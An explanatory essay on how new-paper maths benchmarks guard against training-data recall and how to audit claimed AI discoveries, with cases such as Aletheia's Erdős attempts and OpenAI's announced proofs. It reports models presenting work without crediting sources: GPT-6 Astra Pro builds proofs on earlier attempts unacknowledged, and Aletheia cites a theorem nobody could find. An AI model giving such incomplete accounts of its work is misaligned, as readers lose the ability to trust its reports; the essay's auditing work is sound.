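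Correlation with another test is much weaker evidence about contamination. In the formula from the first section, score = sq + (1 − sq)a, the score is a linear function of ability a. If sq is 0.3 for every model, a model with an ability of 20% scores 44% and one with an ability of 80% scores 86%, but the correlation with any other test doesn't change. A correlation can reveal contamination only if some models benefit more than others.

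A correlation of 0.95 between ArXivMath and FrontierMath scores does not rule out gains from recall. If ArXivMath scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a typical model's score would be about 8 points away from the value that its FrontierMath score predicts, so an 8-point gain from recall would not stand out.

The researchers also checked whether models do better on questions that they wrote themselves. Three models each wrote 65 questions from September papers, and four models answered all of them without tools:

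| Model answering | Questions by GPT-6.1 Sol | Questions by Opus 5.5 | Questions by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.1% | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 83.9% | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.2% | 72.3% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58.5% | 60.8% | 47.7% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, and Gemini did worst on its own questions. Nobody reviewed these questions, so some of Gemini's may have been faulty. Still, there is no sign that a model gains much from having written the test.

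### Old papers as training questions

Dekoninck and colleagues had a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model answer the almost 6,000 questions that their pipelines had made from older papers, then trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on the responses. On questions from April and May 2026, the smaller model gained 2.8 points on ArXivMath and 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv. It also wrote much shorter solutions.

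The 2.8-point gain on ArXivMath is tiny. Editions at that time had around 30 questions, so it amounts to less than two questions out of about 60. The larger gain may not come from better mathematics. In an earlier true-or-false test, three other models tended to label plausible false statements as true, and a small model with the same tendency could improve just by answering "false" more often.

The training set matters more for people who build tests from old papers, because anyone can now cheaply turn thousands of those papers into training questions. A test based on papers from 2015 can no longer be assumed to be fairly safe, since models may have seen the theorems as questions and not just in the middle of long articles.

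### Asking for a proof instead

Asking for a proof makes a remembered answer less useful. In *LemmaBench*, Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026) ask for proofs of lemmas, the smaller results that lead up to a paper's theorems. A program finds the lemmas in a week's arXiv papers. A language model then searches the preceding text for the definitions and assumptions each lemma needs, and another check removes lemmas that still don't make sense on their own. For example, "If F is reciprocal, then G and H are even" is meaningless without definitions of all three functions.

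Using lemmas from papers gives many more questions than ArXivMath. In February 2026, 100 papers yielded 358 usable lemmas. The question includes the lemma's statement, so a model gets no credit for remembering it. Few people will have restated a minor lemma elsewhere.

The drawback is unreliable marking. For the April 2026 lemmas, GPT-5.5 accepted 40.8% of its own proofs, while Gemini 3.1 accepted 65.8% of them. Gemini accepted 69.2% of its own proofs, while GPT-5.5 accepted only 30.8% of them. In the first edition, mathematicians confirmed between 67% and 83% of the proofs that the models had accepted, but they checked only 44 proofs.

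Scores can also differ between editions by more than contamination could plausibly explain. GPT-5 proved 12.3% of the lemmas from August 2025 and 29.6% of those from February 2026, with GPT-5 as the judge both times. A model is unlikely to have trained on the later papers but not the earlier ones. The February lemmas were probably easier, or the researchers' new filters raised the score.

ArXivLean, MathArena's set of Lean questions, avoids the marking problem. Its September 2026 edition has 53 questions, and a checker prevents models from quietly changing the statement. But a person has to confirm that each Lean statement matches the paper and keep only the questions whose proofs are feasible to write in Lean. Without this selection, models score near zero. About half of the questions are in combinatorics, so the test covers a narrower range of mathematics than ArXivMath.

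Writing proofs in Lean also takes programming skill. Opus 5.5 leads ArXivLean with 47.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, though Sol does better on final answers. Dekoninck and colleagues think Opus's stronger coding may explain its lead on ArXivLean. They also suggest a harder version that uses open problems and asks for a proof of either the statement or its negation, so that there is no answer to leak if the problem is really open.

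### Multiple choice and changing numbers

Other designs are easier to mark. *LiveMathematicianBench*, by He, Yu and colleagues, makes multiple-choice questions from theorems that appeared after models' training cutoffs. It uses a sketch of the proof to write wrong options that reflect plausible mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 43.5%. On a stricter version meant to separate reasoning from recognizing the right option, Gemini scored 17.6%, below the 20% that random guessing would give, and GPT-5.4 led with 30.6%.

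Using new papers keeps old answers out of a test, but a model can still exploit the test's format. If the papers really were new to Gemini, recall can't explain why its score fell. The original format apparently let it spot likely answers without deriving them. If Gemini knew some answers and guessed at random among five options on the rest, a score of 43.5% would mean it knew about 29% of the answers. Its score in the stricter format suggests even this estimate is too high.

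In *EternalMath*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) protect the individual question instead, by turning theorems into templates with variable numbers. A program picks the numbers and computes the answer. One example uses n = 181 and has the answer 2¹⁸⁰ × 180!, which has 384 digits. A model that has memorized the answer for another n can't simply repeat it. In a sample of 100 questions, experts agreed with the computed answer 98 times. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 49.4%.

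But this does little against contamination by the source paper, because a model that remembers a general formula can apply it to any n. Ma and colleagues prefer papers from the past two years, but many of these could predate a current model's training cutoff. They also discard questions that are too similar to those in public benchmarks, but this doesn't show whether the model has seen the theorem. Combining their templates with papers from after each model's release would protect against both leaks.

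### Private questions

A private benchmark keeps its questions and answers off the web. FrontierMath keeps all but a few example problems private indefinitely. SOOHAK, which has over 400 problems from 64 mathematicians, is closed for 2026. Such tests can use excellent problems for years, and it would be wasteful to retire those problems after three months.

A model developer may still have seen the questions in a private test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath. In January 2025 Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back. The two had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material it received. For FrontierMath's Tier 4, OpenAI received 28 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld 20.

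Access to the problems is not evidence that a model was trained on them, but its score on those problems can be compared with its score on the ones Epoch held back. If a model solves about half of the problems, the difference between its scores on groups of 28 and 20 has a margin of error of about 29 percentage points. The comparison could therefore reveal that a model had memorized nearly all the accessible problems, but not a modest advantage.

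Outsiders also can't inspect private problems for mistakes. Mistakes are a particular risk when test makers pick problems that current models fail to solve, because models will fail faulty problems too. The MathArena team assembled a set of very hard contest problems this way and, at a late stage, had to discard 12 of its 24 remaining candidates after closer checks.

### Leaks that remain

The date on an arXiv paper may be later than the date its result became public. The cylinder paper's 10/3 result could have appeared earlier in a recorded talk in March, or in a thesis. Peyronnet and colleagues use the latest version of each article regardless of when it was first submitted, so an old paper with a recent correction could be included as new. An evaluator should check the first version, search for the main terms and the authors' talks, and use the earliest date found. For a small test, asking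 the authors is also worthwhile.

If a question's answer follows an old conjecture, the test's builders should write down what a reader of the earlier literature would guess before they run the test, and drop the question if that guess is right. It also helps to have an older model answer without reasoning, since a question it gets right is probably too easy to guess. Models should also label their guesses. GPT-6 Astra labeled all 13 of its wrong answers on ArXivMath as guesses, but it would be more useful to know how many of its correct answers were guesses.

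Stated training cutoffs can be wrong, and post-training may add newer text. A test can guard against both by using only results that became public after the release of the exact version being tested. A company may replace a model without changing its name, so the evaluator has to record the version and the date of each run. Waiting for new papers delays the test by a month or two, but it removes most of the uncertainty about the cutoff.

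Turning off the internet on the test machine may not prevent web search, because a closed model runs on its developer's servers and may have a search tool there. The evaluator should disable both and keep the logs. Asking the model about that morning's news is a simple way to check that it is offline.

Model providers' servers receive every question. First Proof's organizers arranged for providers to keep no record of their later trials, and other evaluators can ask for the same terms. ArXivMath's method also exposes the reference answers, because GPT-6 Astra writes them along with the questions. This exposure matters less when the source paper is public, but it would defeat the purpose of a private test. Test makers can avoid it by writing the questions and answers themselves or by using an open model on their own computers. They should also test all the models within a few days and treat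 the questions as exposed afterwards.

Finally, the source paper may be partly the work of a model. If GPT-6 Astra helped to find the proof of 10/3, we already know the result is within its reach, so a question about it favours that model even if the paper was never in its training data. ArXivMath's original method discarded every paper that mentioned using AI. The method introduced in August has no such step, and Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that some source papers may involve AI. Such a filter catches only papers that disclose AI use, and it would now remove a lot of good mathematics. A better approach is to record which models the authors say they used and report scores with and without the papers that disclose AI use.

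### A protocol for evaluators

1. State what the score is supposed to show, such as the ability to derive new results with known methods. This determines which earlier papers count as contamination.
2. Record the exact model version, its release date and its stated cutoff. Use only results that became public after the release.
3. For each question, keep the source paper, the earliest public date, the answer that older work would suggest, and any AI use that the authors disclose.
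4. Have a mathematician check every question against the paper. Report how many questions failed and why.
5. Turn off web search, confirm that it is off, and save the logs. Report the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the provider's terms for keeping data.
6. Use the same method to write questions from papers that predate the cutoff. Give both sets to a second model of similar ability with an earlier cutoff, so that changes in difficulty don't look like recall.
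7. Report correct guesses separately. Calculate the margin of error from the number of questions, not the number of attempts.
8. Publish the questions after the test, and don't use them again for models released later.

The sixth step roughly doubles the work. An evaluator who skips it can still report a clean score on new papers, but can't estimate how much recall raised the score on old ones. Sample size is a bigger obstacle. For a model that scores 80%, 50 questions give a margin of error of 11 points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 250 questions. At ArXivMath's current rate, collecting that many would take five months, and by then the developer will probably have released a newer model.

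## Is a model's new result already in the literature?

Some problems stay on lists of open questions only because nobody has noticed the published solution, so testing a model on open problems doesn't guarantee that the answers haven't leaked into its training data. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found solutions that were already in the literature, as the news site tokenfeed recounts. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation".

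Finding ten forgotten solutions is useful, but it shows that a model can search the literature, not that it can solve open problems. In early 2026 the website listed 1,179 problems, 41% of them as solved. The label "open" is also easy to misread. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one.

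### Aletheia and 700 Erdős problems

Feng and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, tried all 700 problems that the site still marked as open in December 2025. They used Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, which writes solutions and checks them in ordinary mathematical language. People then graded the solutions that passed its check:

| Stage | Number |
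|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Solutions that people could grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Of the 200 graded solutions, 137 had fundamental errors. Another 50 were correct but answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask. Most often, Aletheia had picked the wrong meaning of a technical term because it hadn't been given the website's definitions. In other cases, a mistake on the website or in Erdős's own writing had made the problem too easy.

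For 5 of the 13 remaining problems, Aletheia found a published solution. Problem 333, for example, follows immediately from a theorem that Erdős had proved with a coauthor before he posed the question. Four more correct solutions were independent rediscoveries. People later found solutions to these problems in the literature, but there was no sign in the log that Aletheia had looked them up. The last four solutions, covering 0.6% of the problems attempted, seemed new. The team's experts thought that none of the four would make a research paper by itself and that some were no harder than student exercises.

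At one point the team had nine results that appeared new. That number fell to five as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts, and to four after the study appeared. The other five results were correct but not new. If the team had announced each result as soon as it had confirmed the mathematics, more than half of its claims to novelty would have been false.

Wouter van Doorn, a reader of the study, caught the last of these when he noticed that the question Aletheia had answered in problem 935 was almost identical to part of problem 367. He had posted the same construction on the page for problem 367 in November 2025.

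Feng and colleagues found it harder to determine whether a solution was already in the literature than to check whether it was correct. They also think people may have discovered the four remaining results years ago and not bothered to publish them.

### Recall that leaves no trace

A model can reproduce something from its training data without attribution, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They read Aletheia's logs to check that it hadn't copied a solution during its run. A log contains the agent's searches and written reasoning, but not the source of each idea. If the agent suddenly writes down the right construction, a reader can't tell from the log whether it came from a paper in the training data or the agent worked it out.

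Problem 397 is an example. Write C(m) for the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. The problem asks whether only finitely many products of different C's are equal to one another. Aletheia found an infinite family of equal products, which begins with

C(3) · C(4) · C(50) = C(2) · C(6) · C(49)

Other people later got the same counterexample from GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, Harmonic's mathematical AI system. Then someone noticed that the problem was essentially a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems and their solutions are widely available online, so this one was probably in both systems' training data. But the identity takes only a few lines to check, and one forum user had called the contest question "too easy", so two strong systems could also have found the same short solution independently.

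The evidence of recall is stronger for problem 1089. The problem is to find the smallest number of points in d-dimensional space that guarantees at least n different distances between them. For n = 2 the answer is d + 2, since at most d + 1 points can all be equally far apart. Aletheia proved that for larger n, the number grows like dⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! as d increases.

Bannai and Bannai had already answered the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia's log contains no record of it opening that paper, but has many references to the 1983 sequel, which has almost the same title and authors. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism. Still, Aletheia openly used a theorem from the sequel for half of the proof. The other half needs only a short construction with strings of zeros and ones, which a capable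 solver could well have found without the remark.

Dates can sometimes rule out a source when logs alone cannot. Van Doorn's comment appeared after the knowledge cutoff of the model behind Aletheia, and the log shows that the agent never opened the page, so it can't have learned the construction from him. It may still have learned the ingredients elsewhere, because experts know the argument well.

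Formal verification doesn't help determine whether a result is new. Lean would accept both Aletheia's solution to problem 397 and a contestant's solution from 2012, because it doesn't compare either with the literature.

### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, all with Lean proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* originally described problems that had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within days, mathematicians found more recent work underlying two of the proofs.

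The first of these is about how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions. The Cohn–Elkies method gives upper limits on this density. The full paper, *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, proves that in d dimensions the method's best limit shrinks roughly like (√(e/2π))ᵈ, or 0.658ᵈ. This is the first improvement in the general rate since 1978. Other researchers conjectured the value in 2020, but nobody had proved it.

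The proof relies on the Mellin transform, an integral that turns a difficult operation on these functions into a reflection and a multiplication by a known factor. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) objects that OpenAI presented this step as its first new idea. He and a coauthor had applied the same transform to the same functions in a 2016 arXiv paper, which he is sure was in the training data. That paper was the first Google result for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform".

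Miller is very probably right about the training data, because developers collect arXiv papers in bulk. But that doesn't show that Astra took the step from his paper. The transform is a natural choice for functions that depend only on the distance from a centre, and OpenAI's paper treats the underlying identity as standard, citing a textbook. Most of the proof comes after this step, and Miller was "deeply impressed" by the result. Still, mathematicians cite earlier work on the same functions whether or not they learned an idea from it, so the omission was a fault.

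The original reference list for that chapter did not include the 2016 paper. The flyingpenguin blog post *ThanksNOTgiving* mentions one citation of the paper, for a preliminary step. OpenAI may have added that citation in a revision.

OpenAI also released accounts of how the model reached each proof. These can't settle the question because they are not the logs. An AI model wrote them after reading the original reasoning and the finished papers, according to OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*. In the account of the ball-packing proof, the model makes a long first attempt that fails before it turns to the Mellin transform. A model that remembered the whole proof would be unlikely to start that way, but it could still have remembered the transform after getting stuck.

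The second result is the first known group that is not sofic. A group is a set with a kind of multiplication, and it is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can approximate every finite piece of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. The Rényi Institute (2026), where the mathematician Gábor Kun works, explains which parts of the proof came from earlier papers. Kun had shown how to split certain finite approximations of a group into well-connected components. Kun and Andreas Thom had shown what follows when there is only one such component. Astra's new step was to match the components and extract a single one to which the Kun–Thom theorem applies.

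OpenAI's manuscript names both theorems as the main inputs, so here the misleading statement was in the announcement. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports both sides. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, argued that the two papers, from 2016 and 2019, show that progress had not stalled. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas, and he blamed the company's publicity. Miller saw deliberate and systematic misconduct. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians, and that it would make small updates to the paper. OpenAI also changed the wording of the announcement.

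Thom at first called the soficity proof "creative and at the same time elementary". According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest*, he later asked publicly whether his private ChatGPT sessions had been part of Astra's training data, and accused OpenAI of misleading him about this. OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts when the article appeared.

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen invites experts to tell him whether the calculations in the proof of a third result look familiar. He complains that the write-up explains routine preparation at length and then introduces the crucial step deep in the paper as if it were obvious. That makes borrowing hard to find, because a reader has to identify the crucial step before searching the literature for it.

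### Navier–Stokes and unpublished drafts

Outsiders can't search for a possible source if it is an unpublished draft. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, pushed by a smooth external force, can reach unbounded speed in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes a group of 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model.

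Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working privately on closely related problems for about a year, using models that included OpenAI's Codex. The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Buckmaster says the pair obtained a similar breakdown for the simpler Euler equations on 15 August. OpenAI says its agents started on 1 September, after the company heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and had a proof on 5 September. Buckmaster first spoke with OpenAI's researchers the next day.

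Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Part of that method was already public. Buckmaster credits the idea of using a smooth force to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, but he knew of almost nobody else pursuing it, Live Science reports. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied the allegation. He told reporters that the company's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method, according to Scientific American.

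The different Euler proof is some evidence against copying, because Euler was the result the pair had finished. The similar Navier–Stokes method could have come from the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa or from private material. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had accessed the pair's data. But Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, notes that the company's first account did not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Popular AI adds that there is no evidence that the drafts trained the model behind the proof. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck would not answer when asked whether the training had involved user data.

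The Euler result came only 17 days before OpenAI's agents started, which left little time to train a model on it, but the company could have had earlier drafts for months. The rumours might have helped even if they contained no mathematics, since OpenAI tried several famous problems after hearing that two had been solved. Examining the training data would not reveal that kind of help.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider issue as whether researchers can safely use the leading companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. At present, they have to rely on the companies' terms and assurances. OpenAI also solved the prize problem as written, but many experts had imagined a version without an external force, which raises a question similar to the one about Aletheia's 50 misread problems.

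Two months later, credit was again an issue with a proof by OpenAI about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on.

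### Answers that nobody had published

Some results can't have come from a stored answer. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart is at most n¹⁺ᵒ⁽¹⁾, meaning it grows more slowly than n¹·⁰¹ or any other fixed power above 1. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Most experts had believed the conjecture, so a model that repeated the literature would have given the wrong answer. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the disproof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the disproof took only a straightforward query.

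The methods of the proof were less new than its result. If we treat points in the plane as complex numbers, two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. The proof uses a number field, a system of numbers that extends the fractions, in which very many numbers have absolute value 1 and a limited denominator. Points built from such a field have many neighbours at distance 1. Mathematicians had already considered number fields for this purpose, and one step of the proof follows an idea that number theorists had used elsewhere.

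The Jacobian conjecture is an even clearer case. It concerns maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant of such a map describes how much the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

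A published answer can go unnoticed. Feng and colleagues mention that an example Marshall Hall published in 1947 disproves Erdős problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later. But few people had worked on that problem. The Jacobian conjecture was famous, and anyone with a computer could have checked a proposed counterexample in minutes, so people would very likely have noticed a published one.

### New answers and new methods

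A result can therefore have a new answer without having a new method, or the reverse. Four Erdős problems discussed by Feng and colleagues illustrate the combinations:

| | The argument follows earlier work | The argument is different |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was in print | Problem 397 | Problem 281 |
| The answer was new | Problem 729 | Problem 1051 |

Someone found an earlier solution to problem 281 after an AI solution had appeared, but the two differ. An audit that checked only whether the problem had already been solved would have missed an original argument. GPT-5.2 Pro seems to have been the first to solve problem 729, but one of the people involved stresses that its argument closely follows earlier human ones. The argument also appears to draw on work by Carl Pomerance. For problem 1051, on whether a certain infinite sum is always irrational, the team found no human argument that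 had directly inspired Aletheia's, though the solution uses a classical test for irrationality.

In practice, many results fall between the two columns. The soficity proof connects two published theorems in a new way, while the disproof of the unit distance conjecture uses known number theory to reach a conclusion few people expected. Both proofs are strong evidence that a model can derive new results with known methods. Whether they also show that it can invent methods depends on whether the steps that seem new had already been published.

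### Conjectures chosen at random

Announcements also give a skewed picture because companies choose what to announce. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news of how many problems the company had tried and failed to solve. Problems whose missing pieces are already in print are easier to solve, so they probably make up a larger share of announced successes than of all open problems.

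Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, avoided this by choosing conjectures at random. Their dataset, OpenConjecture, collects conjectures from recent arXiv papers. A language model labelled 3,030 of them as open, and removing those from papers whose main subject was not mathematics left 2,261. A stronger model checked these and rejected 337. The researchers then drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each.

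Three OpenAI models tried them in turn, each working only on what the previous one had left unresolved:

| Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, no search | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro, no search | 92 | 6 | 11 |

The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures, and 84% of these answers passed a check by another copy of the model that wrote them. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading this as a rate of newly solved problems, because no expert checked the answers and a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

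Many of the answers were also less significant than they seemed. The reviewing models judged about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two models to be objects that any specialist would try first. Some worked only because the conjecture left out a condition. One "literal counterexample", for instance, was a graph with a single point, which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude. By contrast, five of the six counterexamples from GPT-6 Astra Pro needed a non-obvious choice.

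Despite two rounds of filtering, nine of the proofs were for conjectures that a later paper or a revision of the original had already settled. GPT-5.6 Sol could find such papers, and typically made 18 web searches per conjecture. Even so, three of the nine proofs contained an independent argument. Selecting conjectures at random shows how many attempts fail, but it doesn't exclude conjectures with published solutions.

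In the third round, GPT-6 Astra Pro received the earlier attempts along with each conjecture, so it had certainly seen them. Seven of its 11 proofs built on those attempts without acknowledging them. This is weak evidence of how the model would treat a published paper, because it was told to start from the earlier work and was not asked to give credit. Still, it shows that a finished proof may contain little sign of its source.

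### Solving a problem again

Another approach is to ask a model to solve a problem whose solution is too new to be in its training data. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses 110 problems that were open at the start of 2026 and had since been solved, plus 90 that remained open. The model receives each problem as a Lean statement and has to write a proof that two separate checkers accept.

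Choosing problems whose solutions were published after the training cutoff was not enough to keep the test clean. For 55 of the 110 solved problems, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics, and 46 of those 55 involve OpenAI models. A later model from the same family may have learned from its predecessor's work, so Yao and colleagues exclude these problems when testing that family.

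Seven agents attempted 40 of the solved problems and 10 of the open ones with no outside material, with a fixed collection of documents, and with the live web. Without outside material, the agents solved between 0 and 7 of the 40 solved problems. Most of these successes were on three problems that people had solved with short constructions. With the live web, the best agent solved 27, but nearly always after fetching the published solution. No agent solved an open problem without a published solution to work from.

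The best result with web access was thus 20 problems higher than the best without it. Someone who saw only the higher score, 27, would badly overestimate the agents' ability to make discoveries. The closed-book scores may underestimate it, because an agent that found the right idea got nothing if it couldn't express the proof in Lean, and some of the leading agents gave up long before their time ran out.

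The closed-book successes are significant even though there are few of them. If a solution appeared after the cutoff and the agent could not look it up, the agent must have rediscovered it, although it may have learned every idea it used from older papers. The same reasoning rules out that Aletheia copied van Doorn's comment.

### How to audit a result

In a literature audit, experts search for earlier appearances of a result or its main ideas. The audit should start before any announcement. Each of the following steps would have revealed a problem in at least one of the cases above.

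1. Settle what the problem means. Go back to the original statement and its definitions, and make sure that the solution doesn't answer an easier question.
2. Search for the answer in other words. Include contest collections, theses, blogs and comments on related problems. An author who solved the problem by accident, as Bannai and Bannai did, will not have mentioned its name.
3. Mark the two or three steps on which the proof depends and search for each one together with the name of the objects. For the ball-packing proof, four words were enough.
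4. Open every work that the solution or the log mentions, along with its prequels and sequels. Check that the cited theorems exist in the stated form. For problem 652, Aletheia cited a theorem that nobody could find and used exponents that differ from those in the nearest real one.
5. Have a second model search the web for earlier solutions, then read whatever it finds. GPT-5's ten finds in 2025 suggest that models are good at this.
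6. Compare the first public date of each earlier source with the training cutoff. Ask the developer whether it trained on users' conversations, and write down any private contacts or rumours that influenced the choice of problem.
7. Send the proof to the authors of the closest papers and ask them which steps are new to them.
8. Report separately whether the answer and the method appear to be new. State how many problems the model tried, describe the searches, and correct the report when earlier work turns up.

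For a large batch of results, two people can search separately and use the overlap in what they find to estimate how many earlier solutions both have missed. Suppose one finds earlier solutions for 10 results and the other for 8, and 6 of these results are the same. If their searches are independent, about 10 × 8/6, or 13, of the results have earlier solutions. They have found 12 between them, so they have probably missed about one. The true number is likely to be higher, because a remark in an obscure paper is hard for both of them to find.
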